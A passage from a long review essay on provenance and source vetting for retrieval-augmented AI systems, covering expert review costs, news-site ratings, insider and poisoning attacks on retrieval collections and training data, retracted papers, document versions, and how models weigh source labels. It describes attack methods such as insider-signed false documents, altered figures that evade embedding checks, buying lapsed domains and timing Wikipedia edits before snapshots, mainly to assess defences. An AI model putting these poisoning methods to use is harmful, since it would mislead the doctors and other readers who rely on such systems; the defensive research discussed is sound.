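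A language model gave nearly all of these scores. Two graduate students graded 45 pages to calibrate it, and its scores differed from theirs by 0.37 to 0.91 points depending on the criterion, with the largest difference on freshness. Errors of that size make the order of the closely ranked systems doubtful. One of the paper's authors is affiliated with the company that makes Gensee, which came third. Gensee would have come fifth, by a tiny margin, if all eight criteria had counted equally, with no extra weight for content.

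Jin and colleagues argue that a good search tool can make up for a weaker model. They connected two DeepSeek models to two search tools, Tavily and the supposedly better Gensee. The model without step-by-step reasoning scored 76.0 with Gensee and 70.1 with Tavily, but the reasoning model scored slightly lower with Gensee (74.1) than with Tavily (75.8). Because Gensee helped only one of the two models, the result doesn't support a general rule.

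### Respected medical sources that didn't help

Approving the sources doesn't ensure that the model receives the right passages. Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 people with medical training check each stage of a retrieval system, making 80,502 judgements in total. The collection combined PubMed, clinical guidelines, 18 textbooks, StatPearls (a peer-reviewed reference for doctors) and Wikipedia. A medical librarian might approve most of this material, though nobody had picked out individual documents for the questions.

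OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B answered each of 200 questions with and without 16 retrieved passages. Half were real questions from patients, and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages relevant to the question | 22% | 22% |
| Cited passages that were relevant | 41% | 43% |
| Relevant passages that the model cited | 49% | 28% |
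| Answers with no factual error, without retrieval | 68.0% | 39.5% |
| Answers with no factual error, with retrieval | 62.0% | 38.5% |

For 31% of the questions, none of the 16 passages was relevant. With retrieval, 12 more of GPT-4o's 200 answers contained an error. When asked whether poison ivy spreads from person to person, Llama described the comic-book character Poison Ivy because the search had returned passages about her. When asked about the safest dose of the painkiller Advil, GPT-4o answered 400 mg, apparently because several of the retrieved studies had used that dose. Those studies may have been sound, but they didn't address the patient's question.

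Kim and colleagues then added two steps. The model drafted an answer and used it as a better search query, and a filter removed irrelevant passages. On MedQA, a set of exam questions, Llama scored 67.2% without retrieval, at most 66.0% with ordinary retrieval, and 76.2% with both steps. GPT-4o already scored over 92% on MedQA and didn't improve, but the two steps raised its score on a harder exam, MedXpertQA, by 6.6 points.

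Both models are now old, and a current model would probably ignore the comic-book character. The study also had no open-web version, so it can't show whether a vetted collection is better or worse than web search.

### Whether the people who rate news sites agree

A hospital can write its own list of trusted sources, but a general assistant would need ratings for thousands of sites. Several organisations already rate news publishers. NewsGuard's journalists give each site up to 100 points on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects errors, separates news from opinion and discloses who owns it. NewsGuard considers a site with fewer than 60 points unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check, a smaller organisation, rates how factual a site's reporting is.

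In *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of ratings that together covered 11,520 domains. The correlations between pairs of sets ranged from 0.32 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that the scores rise and fall exactly together. They conclude that experts generally agree on which sites are better than others. That is probably true of the best and worst sites, but a few of their examples show how much a site's score can depend on the rater. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 1.

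| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Professional fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Common Dreams | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Suppose an operator admits every site that scores at least 0.60. The New York Times gets in and Breitbart stays out, whichever rater the operator uses. Fox News gets in only under Ad Fontes's ratings, while Common Dreams, a left-wing site, gets in under either organisation's ratings but not under the fact-checkers'. The same cut-off would exclude 29% of the sites that Ad Fontes rated and 80% of those that the fact-checkers rated, partly because each group chose different sites to rate. Even when raters agree about the order of sites, the operator of an approved list therefore still has to decide where to set the cut-off.

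A list of bad sites can also mislead if people treat it as complete. One of the six sets, the Iffy index, names only unreliable sites, so Lin and colleagues gave every site missing from it a perfect score. A site called whatdoesitmean therefore got 1.00, although the fact-checkers had given it 0.

Many sites have no rating. In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), the combined ratings from Lin and colleagues covered 71.5% of the news sites that AI search systems cited and 80.8% of the citations. In *Auditing Google's Search Algorithm* (2024), they covered only 40.9% of the British and American news sources that appeared in Google's results, and most Brazilian sources had no rating. An approved list built from these ratings would, like Wikipedia's list, omit many small and foreign publishers. News is the best-covered subject, and no comparable ratings exist for the websites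 of clinics, garages or software projects.

### Language models as raters

Language models can rate sites much faster than journalists can. Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025), in *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, gave six models the text of 2,286 news homepages and compared their ratings with NewsGuard's. The models correctly classified 85 to 97% of the unreliable sites. They did worse on reliable sites, and the two least accurate models classified 32% and 35% of these as unreliable. Of the sites that Media Bias/Fact Check places in the middle, the same two models classified about three quarters as unreliable, while Gemini 1.5 Flash split them more evenly between reliable and unreliable.

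These error rates might be acceptable for a first pass if people review the rejected sites. Without that review, an operator could lose a third of the good publishers. All six models also rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable outlets in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues suggest that extreme language and misinformation often occurred together in the training data, so a model may mistake ordinary conservative journalism for misinformation. They don't think the models have political preferences.

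In another test, the models received only each site's web address. Gemini's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's from 0.79 to 0.77. A model given only an address must rely on what it learned about the site in training, which may include the published ratings themselves. It could therefore reproduce the experts' ratings of well-known sites quite well but lack information about a site that opened last month or changed owners last week. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, found that larger models more often declined to rate an outlet for lack of information. This is sensible, but it leaves people to assess the obscure sites.

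### What expert review costs

At the Icelandic reviewers' rate of about €10.45 per answer, a service that handled 1,000 questions a day and had a person check every answer would spend about €3.8 million a year, or twice that with two reviewers per answer. Those reviewers were students, and doctors or lawyers would presumably charge more. Readers would also have to wait for their answers.

A monthly audit of 200 answers would cost only €2,090 at the same rate. Reviewers can also save work by judging each source once. The reviewed web answers in Iceland contained 1,088 citations to only 442 different pages, so about 60% of the citations repeated an earlier page. The saving depends on how often questions recur, and it disappears for topics that are new every week.

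Expert judgements can also train software. Kim and colleagues used their experts' labels on 3,200 passages to teach Llama 3.1 to recognise irrelevant ones. Its F1 score rose from 0.52 to 0.62, while GPT-4o scored 0.44 without this training. About four in ten of the passages the trained filter kept were still irrelevant, and it discarded about a third of the relevant ones. The labels recorded whether a passage helped with a question, not whether its source was trustworthy. Einarsson and colleagues propose using their reviewers' flags to build and test an automatic trustworthiness check, but they haven't yet done so.

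Experts don't always agree, so software trained on their verdicts will reflect some of their disagreement. The medical reviewers agreed well on whether a passage supported a statement, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Alpha was only 0.51 on whether a model's statement was true, even though residents and clinical fellows made those judgements.

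### Who should hold the list

Restricting a service to approved sources gives power to whoever approves them. Einarsson and colleagues consider this an uncomfortable position for a public body, especially one that informs voters before a referendum. People disagree about what makes a source trustworthy, and strict vetting can become control over which opinions the public hears. The available ratings aren't neutral either. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) uses Media Bias/Fact Check as its standard but describes it as contested and centred on the English-speaking world.

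The list in the Icelandic prompt shows how easily a questionable source can be included. It came from the classifications on esbvaktin.is, a doctoral student's independent project. It counted the Irish site of the European Movement, which promotes European cooperation, among its reputable news outlets but omitted RÚV, which Icelanders rate as the most politically independent outlet in the survey. One reviewer flagged an article as not neutral because the European Movement had published it.

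Supporters of vetting reply that a system without a list also selects sources. A search engine's ranking and a model's tendencies determine what the reader sees, and in Iceland they left out RÚV, the main public broadcaster, until a technical change brought it back. Because nobody had decided to exclude RÚV, nobody had to defend its absence. A published list at least has an owner, and the public can read it and object, as in the European Movement example. An institution that puts its name on an answer also has a good reason to choose the evidence for it, just as it chooses what else to publish.

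One way to divide the power is to have an independent organisation label the sources, so that the body giving the answers doesn't also judge the evidence. Another is for the operator to consult more than one rater. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, a study of how people reach unreliable websites, used both NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check so that no single organisation's definition would determine its results. An assistant could do the same and treat a site as disputed when the raters disagree.

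With disclosure, the service excludes nothing, but shows where each claim came from and what is known about the source, and leaves the decision to the reader. Readers may not make much use of this information. *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality* tested a browser extension that displays NewsGuard's ratings, and found that it had little effect on the average person's choice of news and didn't reduce false beliefs. Labels beside a single answer might work better than labels across the whole web, but Einarsson and colleagues say that their suggestions for disclosure still need testing with users.

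A service could also let people choose which sources it searches before they ask a question, for example by allowing only official documents or excluding opinion pieces. Few mainstream assistants offer ordinary users that control. It suits a researcher who knows the field, but someone new to a subject won't know which sites to exclude, and a committed voter may exclude every outlet he disagrees with.

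The objection about power matters much more for some questions than for others. A hospital is responsible for the doses it recommends, and few people would want it to give a discredited website equal standing for the sake of balance. An official list of acceptable opinions on a referendum would be hard to defend. The Icelandic prompt contained a useful compromise, although the model often did not follow its advice on sources. The prompt allowed the sites of parties and campaign groups as evidence of what those groups believe, but not as evidence for factual claims. A list that states the permitted use of each source could include both campaigns without treating either one's figures as established fact.

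## Whether a known origin means sound content

The French text of an EU directive on the working hours of road transport workers originally required companies to keep records for at least one year. The period should have been two years, and the EU later published a correction. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, found the one-year version still circulating on the web and in a public dataset of EU law. The one-year version is an authentic official text that nobody has tampered with, so a signature on it would be valid.

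Critics say the basic weakness of verified origin is that a valid signature doesn't mean the supplier is right. Expert approval has a similar weakness, because it usually extends to later changes and to documents the expert has not read. An approved source can start supplying bad material when an insider edits a document, its domain gets a new owner, somebody alters a page just before a system copies it, or new findings overturn a document that used to be sound.

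### Insiders with a valid key

An employee authorized to publish for an agency can sign a false document, and the signature will still verify. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) studies this problem in retrieval systems for government agencies. The first version of the paper describes software that checks each new document's signature, removes hidden text, ranks trusted sources higher, and compares new documents with those already in the collection. The test used 500 Wikipedia passages, 63 attack documents and 200 questions. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

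| Attacker | No defence | Signature and hidden-text checks only | Comparison with existing documents only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider without a signature | 13.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Outsider with a forged signature | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Someone who hides text in a document | 8.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider with a valid key | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Insider who also knows the defence | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

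Checking signatures worked no better against insiders than having no defence. Comparing documents stopped every attack even without signatures, so the 0.0% in the last column is weak evidence that verifying origin helps. The attacks were also weak, succeeding at most 13% of the time without any defence, compared with over 90% in Zou and colleagues' main experiment. Patil simulated the signatures with HMAC, the shared-key method, so the test did not involve real publishers' keys.

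Patil then tried a harder case, in which an insider replaces 20 existing documents with copies that differ in a single number, such as a year. This attack succeeded on 17.5% of the questions. The software checked only new documents against the collection, so it never examined the replacements.

Examining the altered copies might not have helped. One of the rules flags a document as a possible contradiction if its similarity to an authoritative document is between 0.55 and 0.92, meaning it covers the same topic but differs noticeably. The altered copies had an average similarity of 0.9964 to the originals, so this rule would have treated them as near-duplicates. However, a genuine revision of an old guideline could easily fall within the flagged range.

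The first version also offers a mathematical limit on attacks by outsiders. If p is the share of documents with a valid signature, then

success rate with signature checks ≤ (1 − p) × success rate without them

With 99% of documents signed, this would reduce a success rate of 90% to 0.9%. But that figure assumes that an attack weakens in proportion to the unsigned share of the collection, and Zou and colleagues showed that five passages among millions can be enough for an attack to succeed. If those five are in the unsigned 1%, the attacker may still control the answer to the chosen question. The limit is reliable only when every document has a valid signature and no key holder is dishonest or careless with the key.

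### Changed figures that embeddings miss

The later version of *RAGShield* addresses false numbers in official documents, which Kapelinski and Kreutz point out is a different problem from the earlier version's. Patil argues that an insider with a valid key defeats any defence that checks only signatures, and that defences based on embeddings cannot make up for this. An embedding mostly reflects a passage's topic, which stays the same if someone changes a tax deduction from $15,000 to $65,000.

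In Patil's test, detectors with thresholds of 0.05 and 0.08 for the change in an embedding caught none of 174 altered figures. This contradicts the claim in the paper's first version that even a change from $15,000 to $15,500 would move the embedding away from those of other documents on the topic. The similarity of 0.9964 in the first version's results suggests that the later version is right.

Patil's remedy is to compare the numbers directly. Software extracts each figure along with what it describes, such as the standard deduction for a single taxpayer, and stores it in a register with the figures from other sources. If a retrieved passage disagrees with the register, the software replaces it with a passage from the most trusted source that gives the agreed value. A calendar of expected changes helps catch suspicious updates. The US tax authority, the IRS, usually announces new amounts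 in October or November, so a change in March would prompt a person to check it. An attacker's explanation for a new amount, however plausible, has no effect because the software compares only the values.

The main test used 2,742 passages from real IRS documents and 430 attacks that Patil generated from them. None of the attacks succeeded against the defence, while 82% succeeded against defences based on embeddings. In a small test where a language model wrote the answers, it got all eight questions wrong without the defence and seven right with it. The remaining error occurred because the software failed to match $185 with $185.00.

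These results come from one author, who built both the defence and the attacks and wrote his own versions of the competing methods. The software finds figures using hand-written patterns designed for US government documents, and it misses numbers written as words. When Patil tested attackers who knew about the defence and wrote figures in unusual ways, 43 of 139 attempts (31%) got through. This rate is a better guide to what a determined insider could do than the 0%. Patil suggests having a language model extract the figures instead, but planted text might mislead that model.

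The method also needs several sources, most of them correct. In another test with three sources, it detected 83% of false figures when all three were correct and 46% when all three were wrong. It would suit drug doses fairly well, since formularies, leaflets and guidelines all state them. But if an insider deleted the word "not" from a warning, the method would have no figure to compare.

### New owners and short-lived edits

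An attacker without insider access can still control what a trusted web address serves by buying the address if it comes up for sale. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied this for training data in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, using datasets that list the web addresses of images without storing the images. Anyone who uses such a dataset has to download the images from whoever owns the addresses at the time.

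They calculated how cheaply someone could buy lapsed domains, and they also bought six from each of ten datasets and recorded who requested images from them. Their servers returned only error messages, but logged more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have altered. One dataset already contained lapsed domains on the day of its release because collecting it had taken nearly a year. A hospital that spends a year assembling a list of approved sites could have the same problem.

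Carlini and colleagues also looked for evidence that anyone had already carried out this attack and found none. The one domain in their search that fitted the pattern belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. Their study shows that the attack was cheap and feasible in 2023, but not that it was common.

An attacker may need control of a page on a site such as Wikipedia for only a short time. Editors undo most vandalism quickly, but many AI developers use copies of the whole site that Wikipedia publishes on a regular schedule. A false edit made just before the copying stays in that copy even if an editor corrects the live page ten minutes later. The 6.5% that Zou and colleagues cite is Carlini and colleagues' estimate of the share of English articles in a copy that an attacker could alter this way. For 35 other languages, the median estimate was 8.2% and the highest was 25.3%. Carlini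 and colleagues made no edits themselves, and they expect bans and limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below these figures.

In both cases a retrieval system's provenance records would correctly show that the text came from an approved domain or from Wikipedia on a certain date. The operator could look up when a domain last changed owners, as Carlini and colleagues did, and review any source whose domain had been sold since its approval.

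A pinned hash, which the operator stores when an expert approves a document, gives stronger protection but also blocks harmless changes. Carlini and colleagues compared 3.3 million images downloaded in 2018 with what the same addresses returned in 2023. About 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched exactly. A hash check would have rejected the other 1.8 million, though most were probably the same images resized or saved in another format.

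For timed edits, they suggest waiting. Wikipedia could hold each copy for a day and apply corrections from trusted editors before releasing it. By their estimate, editors undo about 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. Wikipedia could also copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, so that an attacker couldn't predict when to act. With an average of 2.5 hours to detect a bad edit, the share of articles protected would be about

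1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.90

The hospital could likewise wait a day before loading changes from sites that many people can edit. It should probably exempt the drug regulator, because delaying a notice about a contaminated medicine by a day could be dangerous. Waiting does little against a plausible false edit, since editors may leave it in place for months.

### Papers that journals have retracted

A document can also become unreliable even if its text never changes, as when a journal retracts a paper. Several recent tests examined whether AI assistants warn users about retracted papers.

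Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tested nine free assistants between June and September 2025. They chose 15 retracted papers, including the ten most cited, and asked each assistant five questions about each paper: two for an overview or a list of articles on the paper's topic, one for a summary of the paper, and two about whether and why the journal had retracted it. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for researchers, didn't do so for any paper. In the overviews and lists, the assistants included between 2 and 8 of the retracted papers without a warning.

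The scoring was strict, so an assistant that described a paper as "heavily criticized" without mentioning the retraction got no credit. The results also cover only free versions from 2025. Labenbacher and colleagues suspect that the research tools did badly because their databases don't regularly add updates from services such as PubMed, but they couldn't confirm this.

*AI misuse of retracted literature* (Yao, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested AI assistants with questions about 93 retracted papers on stem cells. Each question described a paper's conclusion and asked which study had reached it, so a good search would find the retracted paper. The important result is how often the assistant then warned the user. ChatGPT-4o used retracted papers in 74 answers and mentioned the retraction in 46. Grok 3 used them in 69 and mentioned the retraction in 32. DeepSeek used only one, but it invented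 references in 82 of its answers.

Models do worse at recognizing retracted papers when they can't search. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 well-known retracted papers. In 82 to 88% of cases, the models answered that the paper had not been retracted, often because the abstract didn't mention a retraction. A retrieval system has much the same problem when it retrieves a passage from a retracted paper.

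Thelwall also used the models to check thousands of published articles for clear errors. Depending on the journal and the model, they flagged such errors in 58 to 100% of the articles they gave a verdict on. Because they flagged so many articles, their verdicts can't replace retraction notices.

Software can obtain retraction notices without judging the papers. Gracia took 397 papers from a public database of retractions and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free index of research, where 392 were correctly marked as retracted. A retrieval system could check every paper against such an index each night and remove the retracted ones or add a warning.

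To measure whether this works, *Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for systems that write about research:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

An answer with 20 supporting citations would score 0.95 if one of the cited papers had been retracted and the answer didn't mention the retraction. A system that cites widely may average about 0.998 because retractions are rare. An operator would learn more by testing the system on subjects where journals have retracted many papers.

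### Documents with a newer version

A retraction produces a public notice, but a company that changes its refund period from 30 days to 60 may just upload a new file and leave the old one in place. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses a similar example to show that both versions will be nearly equally similar to a question about the policy. The paper also reports that VersionRAG, a system that tracks how versions are related, correctly answered 90% of questions about changing documents, compared with 58% for ordinary retrieval.

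The newest version of a document isn't always the right one. *VersionRAG* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who needs to know how stable a function is in version 15.14.0 of the programming tool Node.js. Ordinary retrieval also returns passages about versions 14 and 16, and in version 16 the function is marked for removal. Deleting old documents would leave some users without the text they need. *ContextNest* (2026) describes a simpler arrangement for collections where only the current text matters. The search returns only documents with the status "published" and ignores archived ones.

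Gracia tested whether five models could identify which version of a text applies when given both the original and corrected wording. The test used 59 official EU texts and presented each pair of versions in both orders.

| What the model saw | Corrected version chosen |
|---|---|
| The two passages | 53.4% |
| The passages, with the name of the law and the location of the text | 53.4% |
| The same, with the date of each passage and a label for the correction | 92.9% |

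Without the labels, the models did little better than chance, and the four larger ones mostly chose whichever passage came second. With the labels, those four chose the corrected version 99 to 100% of the time, while the smallest model, Mistral 7B, chose it only 65% of the time.

The labelled test was easy because the label practically revealed the answer. Gracia also co-founded a company that sells tools in this area, and an AI model did nearly all the reading and classification, with a law student checking only some examples. Still, the result makes sense, because a rule to keep records for one year sounds as reasonable as a rule to keep them for two, and the wording alone can't show which is in force.

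### What a known origin still contributes

Supporters of verified origin accept these limits but argue that signatures reduce the number of suspects. If a system accepts only signed documents, an outsider can't plant text just by publishing a web page. The remaining suspects are people who hold a key or can use the publishing system, perhaps a few dozen in a government agency. When someone finds a false figure, the staff can trace it to one account and check everything else that account supplied. An employee who knows this may also be less tempted to plant false text.

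Patil expresses part of this argument as a formula. If D is the chance that checks on content stop an insider's document and F is the chance that investigators later trace one that got through, then

overall defence = D + (1 − D) × F

With D at 0.6 and F at 0.9, the overall defence would be 0.96. This calculation gives catching the culprit the same value as preventing the harm, although catching the culprit does little to help a patient who has already received the wrong dose. Tracing an account may also lead to an innocent person whose password was stolen.

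The reply is stronger for outdated documents than it first appears. Although there is no wrongdoer to identify when a guideline is replaced, a provenance record can contain a document's date, its status and a link to its successor. The labels that helped in Gracia's test gave this kind of information. A record made when the document arrives won't include later corrections, so somebody has to keep it up to date.

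### Controls for each failure

Different failures need different controls, and each control leaves something uncovered.

| Failure | Main control | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| An insider adds or edits a document | A second person approves every change, and pinned hashes block unapproved ones | A false change that both people approve |
| A domain gets a new owner | Pinned hashes, and a new review after any change of ownership | A new page that somebody approves before noticing the sale |
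| Somebody alters a page just before a system copies it | A waiting period, then a comparison with the current page | A false edit that nobody corrects in time |
| A newer version replaces a document | Review dates and links between versions | A replacement that comes out between reviews |
| A journal retracts a paper | A retraction feed, meaning a regularly updated list of retractions | A bad paper that no journal has retracted |
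| One source gives a wrong figure | Comparison of figures across sources | An error that most of the sources share |

Pinned hashes protect against insiders only if the person who edits documents can't also change the stored hashes. In the hospital, the librarian could upload a document and a pharmacist could approve its hash under a separate login. This would have blocked the in-place replacements in the first version of *RAGShield*, unless the pharmacist missed the changed number. The software should show her exactly what differs from the previous version, since few people would spot one altered digit in a 200-page manual.

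Some of these controls work against each other. A pinned hash also blocks the ministry's corrections, so doctors will get outdated advice for three weeks if approvals take that long. A comparison of sources will flag the first guideline with a new dose because it differs from all the others. The hospital needs someone who can approve urgent changes quickly, but that person's account then becomes especially valuable to an attacker.

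The comparison should also happen before the model writes its answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a test of research agents, found that one plausible but conflicting document could mislead them even when they could have worked out the right answer from the available records. Stronger checking by the agents recovered much, but not all, of the lost accuracy.

None of these controls catches an error that the original publisher made and nobody has noticed. One of the papers in Labenbacher and colleagues' test was a 2006 study in *Nature* of a protein thought to impair memory in Alzheimer's disease. The journal retracted it in 2024 because of manipulated images. For most of the 18 years in between, the paper would have passed every check in the table. It came from a respected journal, its text hadn't changed, it carried no warning notice, and many later papers cited it. The problem was found only after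 people examined the images.

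## Whether models take account of where text came from

Suppose the hospital's software has verified that one passage comes from the health ministry and another from a forum, and the two recommend different doses of the same drug. The software writes the source above each passage and gives both passages to the model. This helps the doctor only if the model gives the ministry's passage more weight. Otherwise, software outside the model has to remove or block text according to its provenance record.

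### Signs of credibility in the text itself

Early evidence on how models weigh conflicting text was discouraging. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected real web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave each of five models, including GPT-4, one paragraph supporting "yes" and one supporting "no", and recorded which paragraph the model's answer agreed with.

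They also edited the paragraphs to see what made them more persuasive. Adding scientific references or using a more neutral tone made little difference or even made a paragraph less persuasive. Adding an opening line to introduce the text as being about the question made it substantially more persuasive. This is a problem for retrieval systems because a passage that closely resembles the question is more likely to enter the context and, once there, more likely to determine the answer.

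Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so the paragraphs they gave the models usually did not identify their publisher. Their result is about the style of a text, which is a poor guide to its origin. A model that relied heavily on references would be easy to mislead with invented ones.

### Invented sources with conflicting facts

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) named the sources but invented them all. They also invented the people, buildings and events in the questions, so that a model couldn't know the answers from training. Each question came with two tables of facts that differed in one value, such as a person's nationality. One table might be attributed to the civil registry of an imaginary town and the other to a social media user called @GrantedMortal7505.

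The experiment used 7,440 such pairs, each in both orders, and 13 open-weight models. If A is the value in the first table, the measure of preference is

preference = P(A, with sources named) − P(A, with no sources named)

For example, if a model gives A a probability of 50% without sources and 62% when the registry is named as A's source, its preference for the registry over the other source is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the first probability removes the effect of any tendency to favor one value regardless of source.

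All 13 models favoured a claim with a named source over one marked "No source available". They generally ranked government agencies first and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. These are reasonable defaults when nothing else is known about a source. However, the models had no evidence that any of these agencies existed, so an attacker might make a false claim somewhat more convincing to a model just by attributing it to an official-sounding body.

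Repetition could reverse the order. Schuster and colleagues set one government table against a social media claim that appeared in three different ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference | Source that models then favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points | Social media |
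| One table naming both users | 6.2 points | Government |

The models gave a repeated claim more weight mostly because they saw the text twice, even when the same user had supplied both copies. A person might reasonably give more weight to a claim that two independent witnesses make. Because the models respond to repetition itself, five planted passages that repeat one falsehood could outweigh a single correct passage from the ministry, even if every source is correctly named.

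Removing duplicates would solve the problem in this experiment, but real documents often make the same claim in different words. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, though usually not enough to restore the original order. Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to give the same answer whether or not a table was repeated, and added an instruction to consider credibility. In the contest between government and social media, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. The training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to new types of source.

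The models in these tests had to answer without reasoning first. Schuster and colleagues also added the option "Can't be answered". When no sources were named, the prompt gave no way to tell which value was right, yet seven of the 13 models gave that option a probability under 3%. A current model that reasons before it answers might do better, but the study doesn't test this.

### Preferences for familiar names

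A real source's reputation can affect which items models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on items with the same content under different source names. Some of the models' preferences were sensible. They chose the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but only 19% when they were about computer vision.

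Other source preferences depended on details that shouldn't matter. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when it was identified by name, but 53% when it was identified by its X handle. Some models preferred sources with fewer followers, and models often responded differently to the year a source was established than to its equivalent age. Prompts telling models to disregard the source were largely ineffective. Khan and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit these preferences by imitating a trusted brand.

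Newer models show similar preferences when they run their own searches. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 4,822 requests for products, hotels and research papers. It compared items that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the results but came from different sites. In all three areas, every model favoured some sites and avoided others. For instance, ten favoured Booking.com and half avoided Expedia.

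They then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model favoured and the better one from a site it avoided, the agent chose the worse item 68% of the time. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were swapped, and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral. These figures are medians across models and areas, and they count only cases where the agent chose exactly one of the two items.

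The favoured sites might have had better items in ways that the listed requirements didn't capture. To test this, Song and colleagues kept each item's content fixed and changed only the source attached to it. Attaching a favoured source raised the item's chance of selection for every model in every area.

Models clearly take account of where text came from, but how much weight they give each source depends mostly on training, not on any decision by the operator. A hospital, for example, may have approved a small country's drug formulary that a model has rarely encountered, and rejected a famous health website. Song and colleagues reduced these preferences for certain sources by supplying missing information about items or by adding a prompt against preconceptions about sources. They also found a likely cause in a training experiment. When one source appeared more often with the better item,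 the model learned to favour the source itself.

### Testing whether a trust label changes an action

An operator can state which sources an agent may rely on. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose its next action. The study checked the tool and two details of each action separately, because an agent may be allowed to use a source for one and not another. For example, an agent shouldn't use a customer's old address record to decide where to send a new parcel, but the record doesn't conflict with the decision to send one.

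In the main test, the prompt contained good evidence for the correct action and a policy on which sources to rely on. The team added a statement to the prompt in two versions, which differed only in whether the statement was marked as coming from a trusted current source or an untrusted external one. In one task, the correct action was to exchange an item, and the added statement said to cancel the order instead.

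Across five open-weight models, changing the label changed the audited choice in 5.4% of cases where the statement competed with the correct action, and in 1.7% of cases where it supported that action. These are not error rates, and a low figure could be good or bad. When the choice stayed the same, the model may have had enough good evidence to choose correctly under either label, or it may have followed the competing statement both times and ignored the warning.

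The published error rates make it possible to partly separate these explanations. The first two shares in the table are calculated from those rates.

| Choice with the "trusted" mark | Choice with the "untrusted" mark | Share of competing cases | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | About 87% | Other evidence settled the choice |
| Wrong | Wrong | About 8% | The model ignored the mark or would have erred anyway |
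| Wrong | Correct | 4.0% | The model discounted the untrusted statement |
| Correct | Wrong | 1.2% | The "untrusted" mark led to a worse choice |

The low figure is therefore mostly a good result in this test. The models got 6.7% of the choices wrong even without any added statement, which could account for much of the errors in the second row. An untrusted competing statement raised the error rate to 9.5%. The scoring in the third row is also a little harsh, since following a trusted record that contradicts the other evidence isn't obviously a mistake.

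A model's sensitivity to the label was a poor indicator of its reliability. DeepSeek-V2-Lite changed its choice most often, in 15.0% of competing cases, but still got 28.1% wrong when the statement was marked "untrusted". Qwen3 4B changed its choice in only 0.8% and got 3.0% wrong.

Liao and colleagues also measured how strongly the models favoured the correct choice before answering. An untrusted competing statement reduced this score about half as much as a trusted one (1.10 versus 2.08 in log-odds). The warning evidently weakened the statement's influence without removing it.

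That remaining influence can matter when good evidence is missing. In one task, a user had authorised two bags, while an old saved preference was for four. Qwen3 4B chose two when it had both. It chose four after the team removed the user's authorisation, and two again after they also removed the old preference. The same pattern appeared in 2.4% of comparisons across four models. A test with complete evidence would not have revealed the problem, and a real agent may well encounter it when a search fails or a record doesn't load.

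With the policy, models made the wrong choice 9.5% of the time when the competing statement was untrusted, down from 14.9% without it. Nearly all models improved, but by very different amounts. Mistral's error rate fell from 20.8% to 2.7%, while DeepSeek's rose slightly. Errors also fell when the competing statement was trusted, and the share of choices that depended on the mark barely changed (5.1% without the policy and 5.4% with it). The policy seems to have made the models more careful overall, with little effect on how much they relied on the mark.

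Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence, so their rates don't measure how often such errors happen in ordinary use. The mark was also just a line of text in the prompt, and an agent might respond differently to text that arrives from a web page or an email.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

If models don't use labels reliably, developers can train them to. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, put a label of high, medium or low credibility in front of each document. Their formula combines relevance to the question, age and the source's reliability. With relevance R and reliability S on a scale from 1 to 3, a document's age T, and an age limit t,

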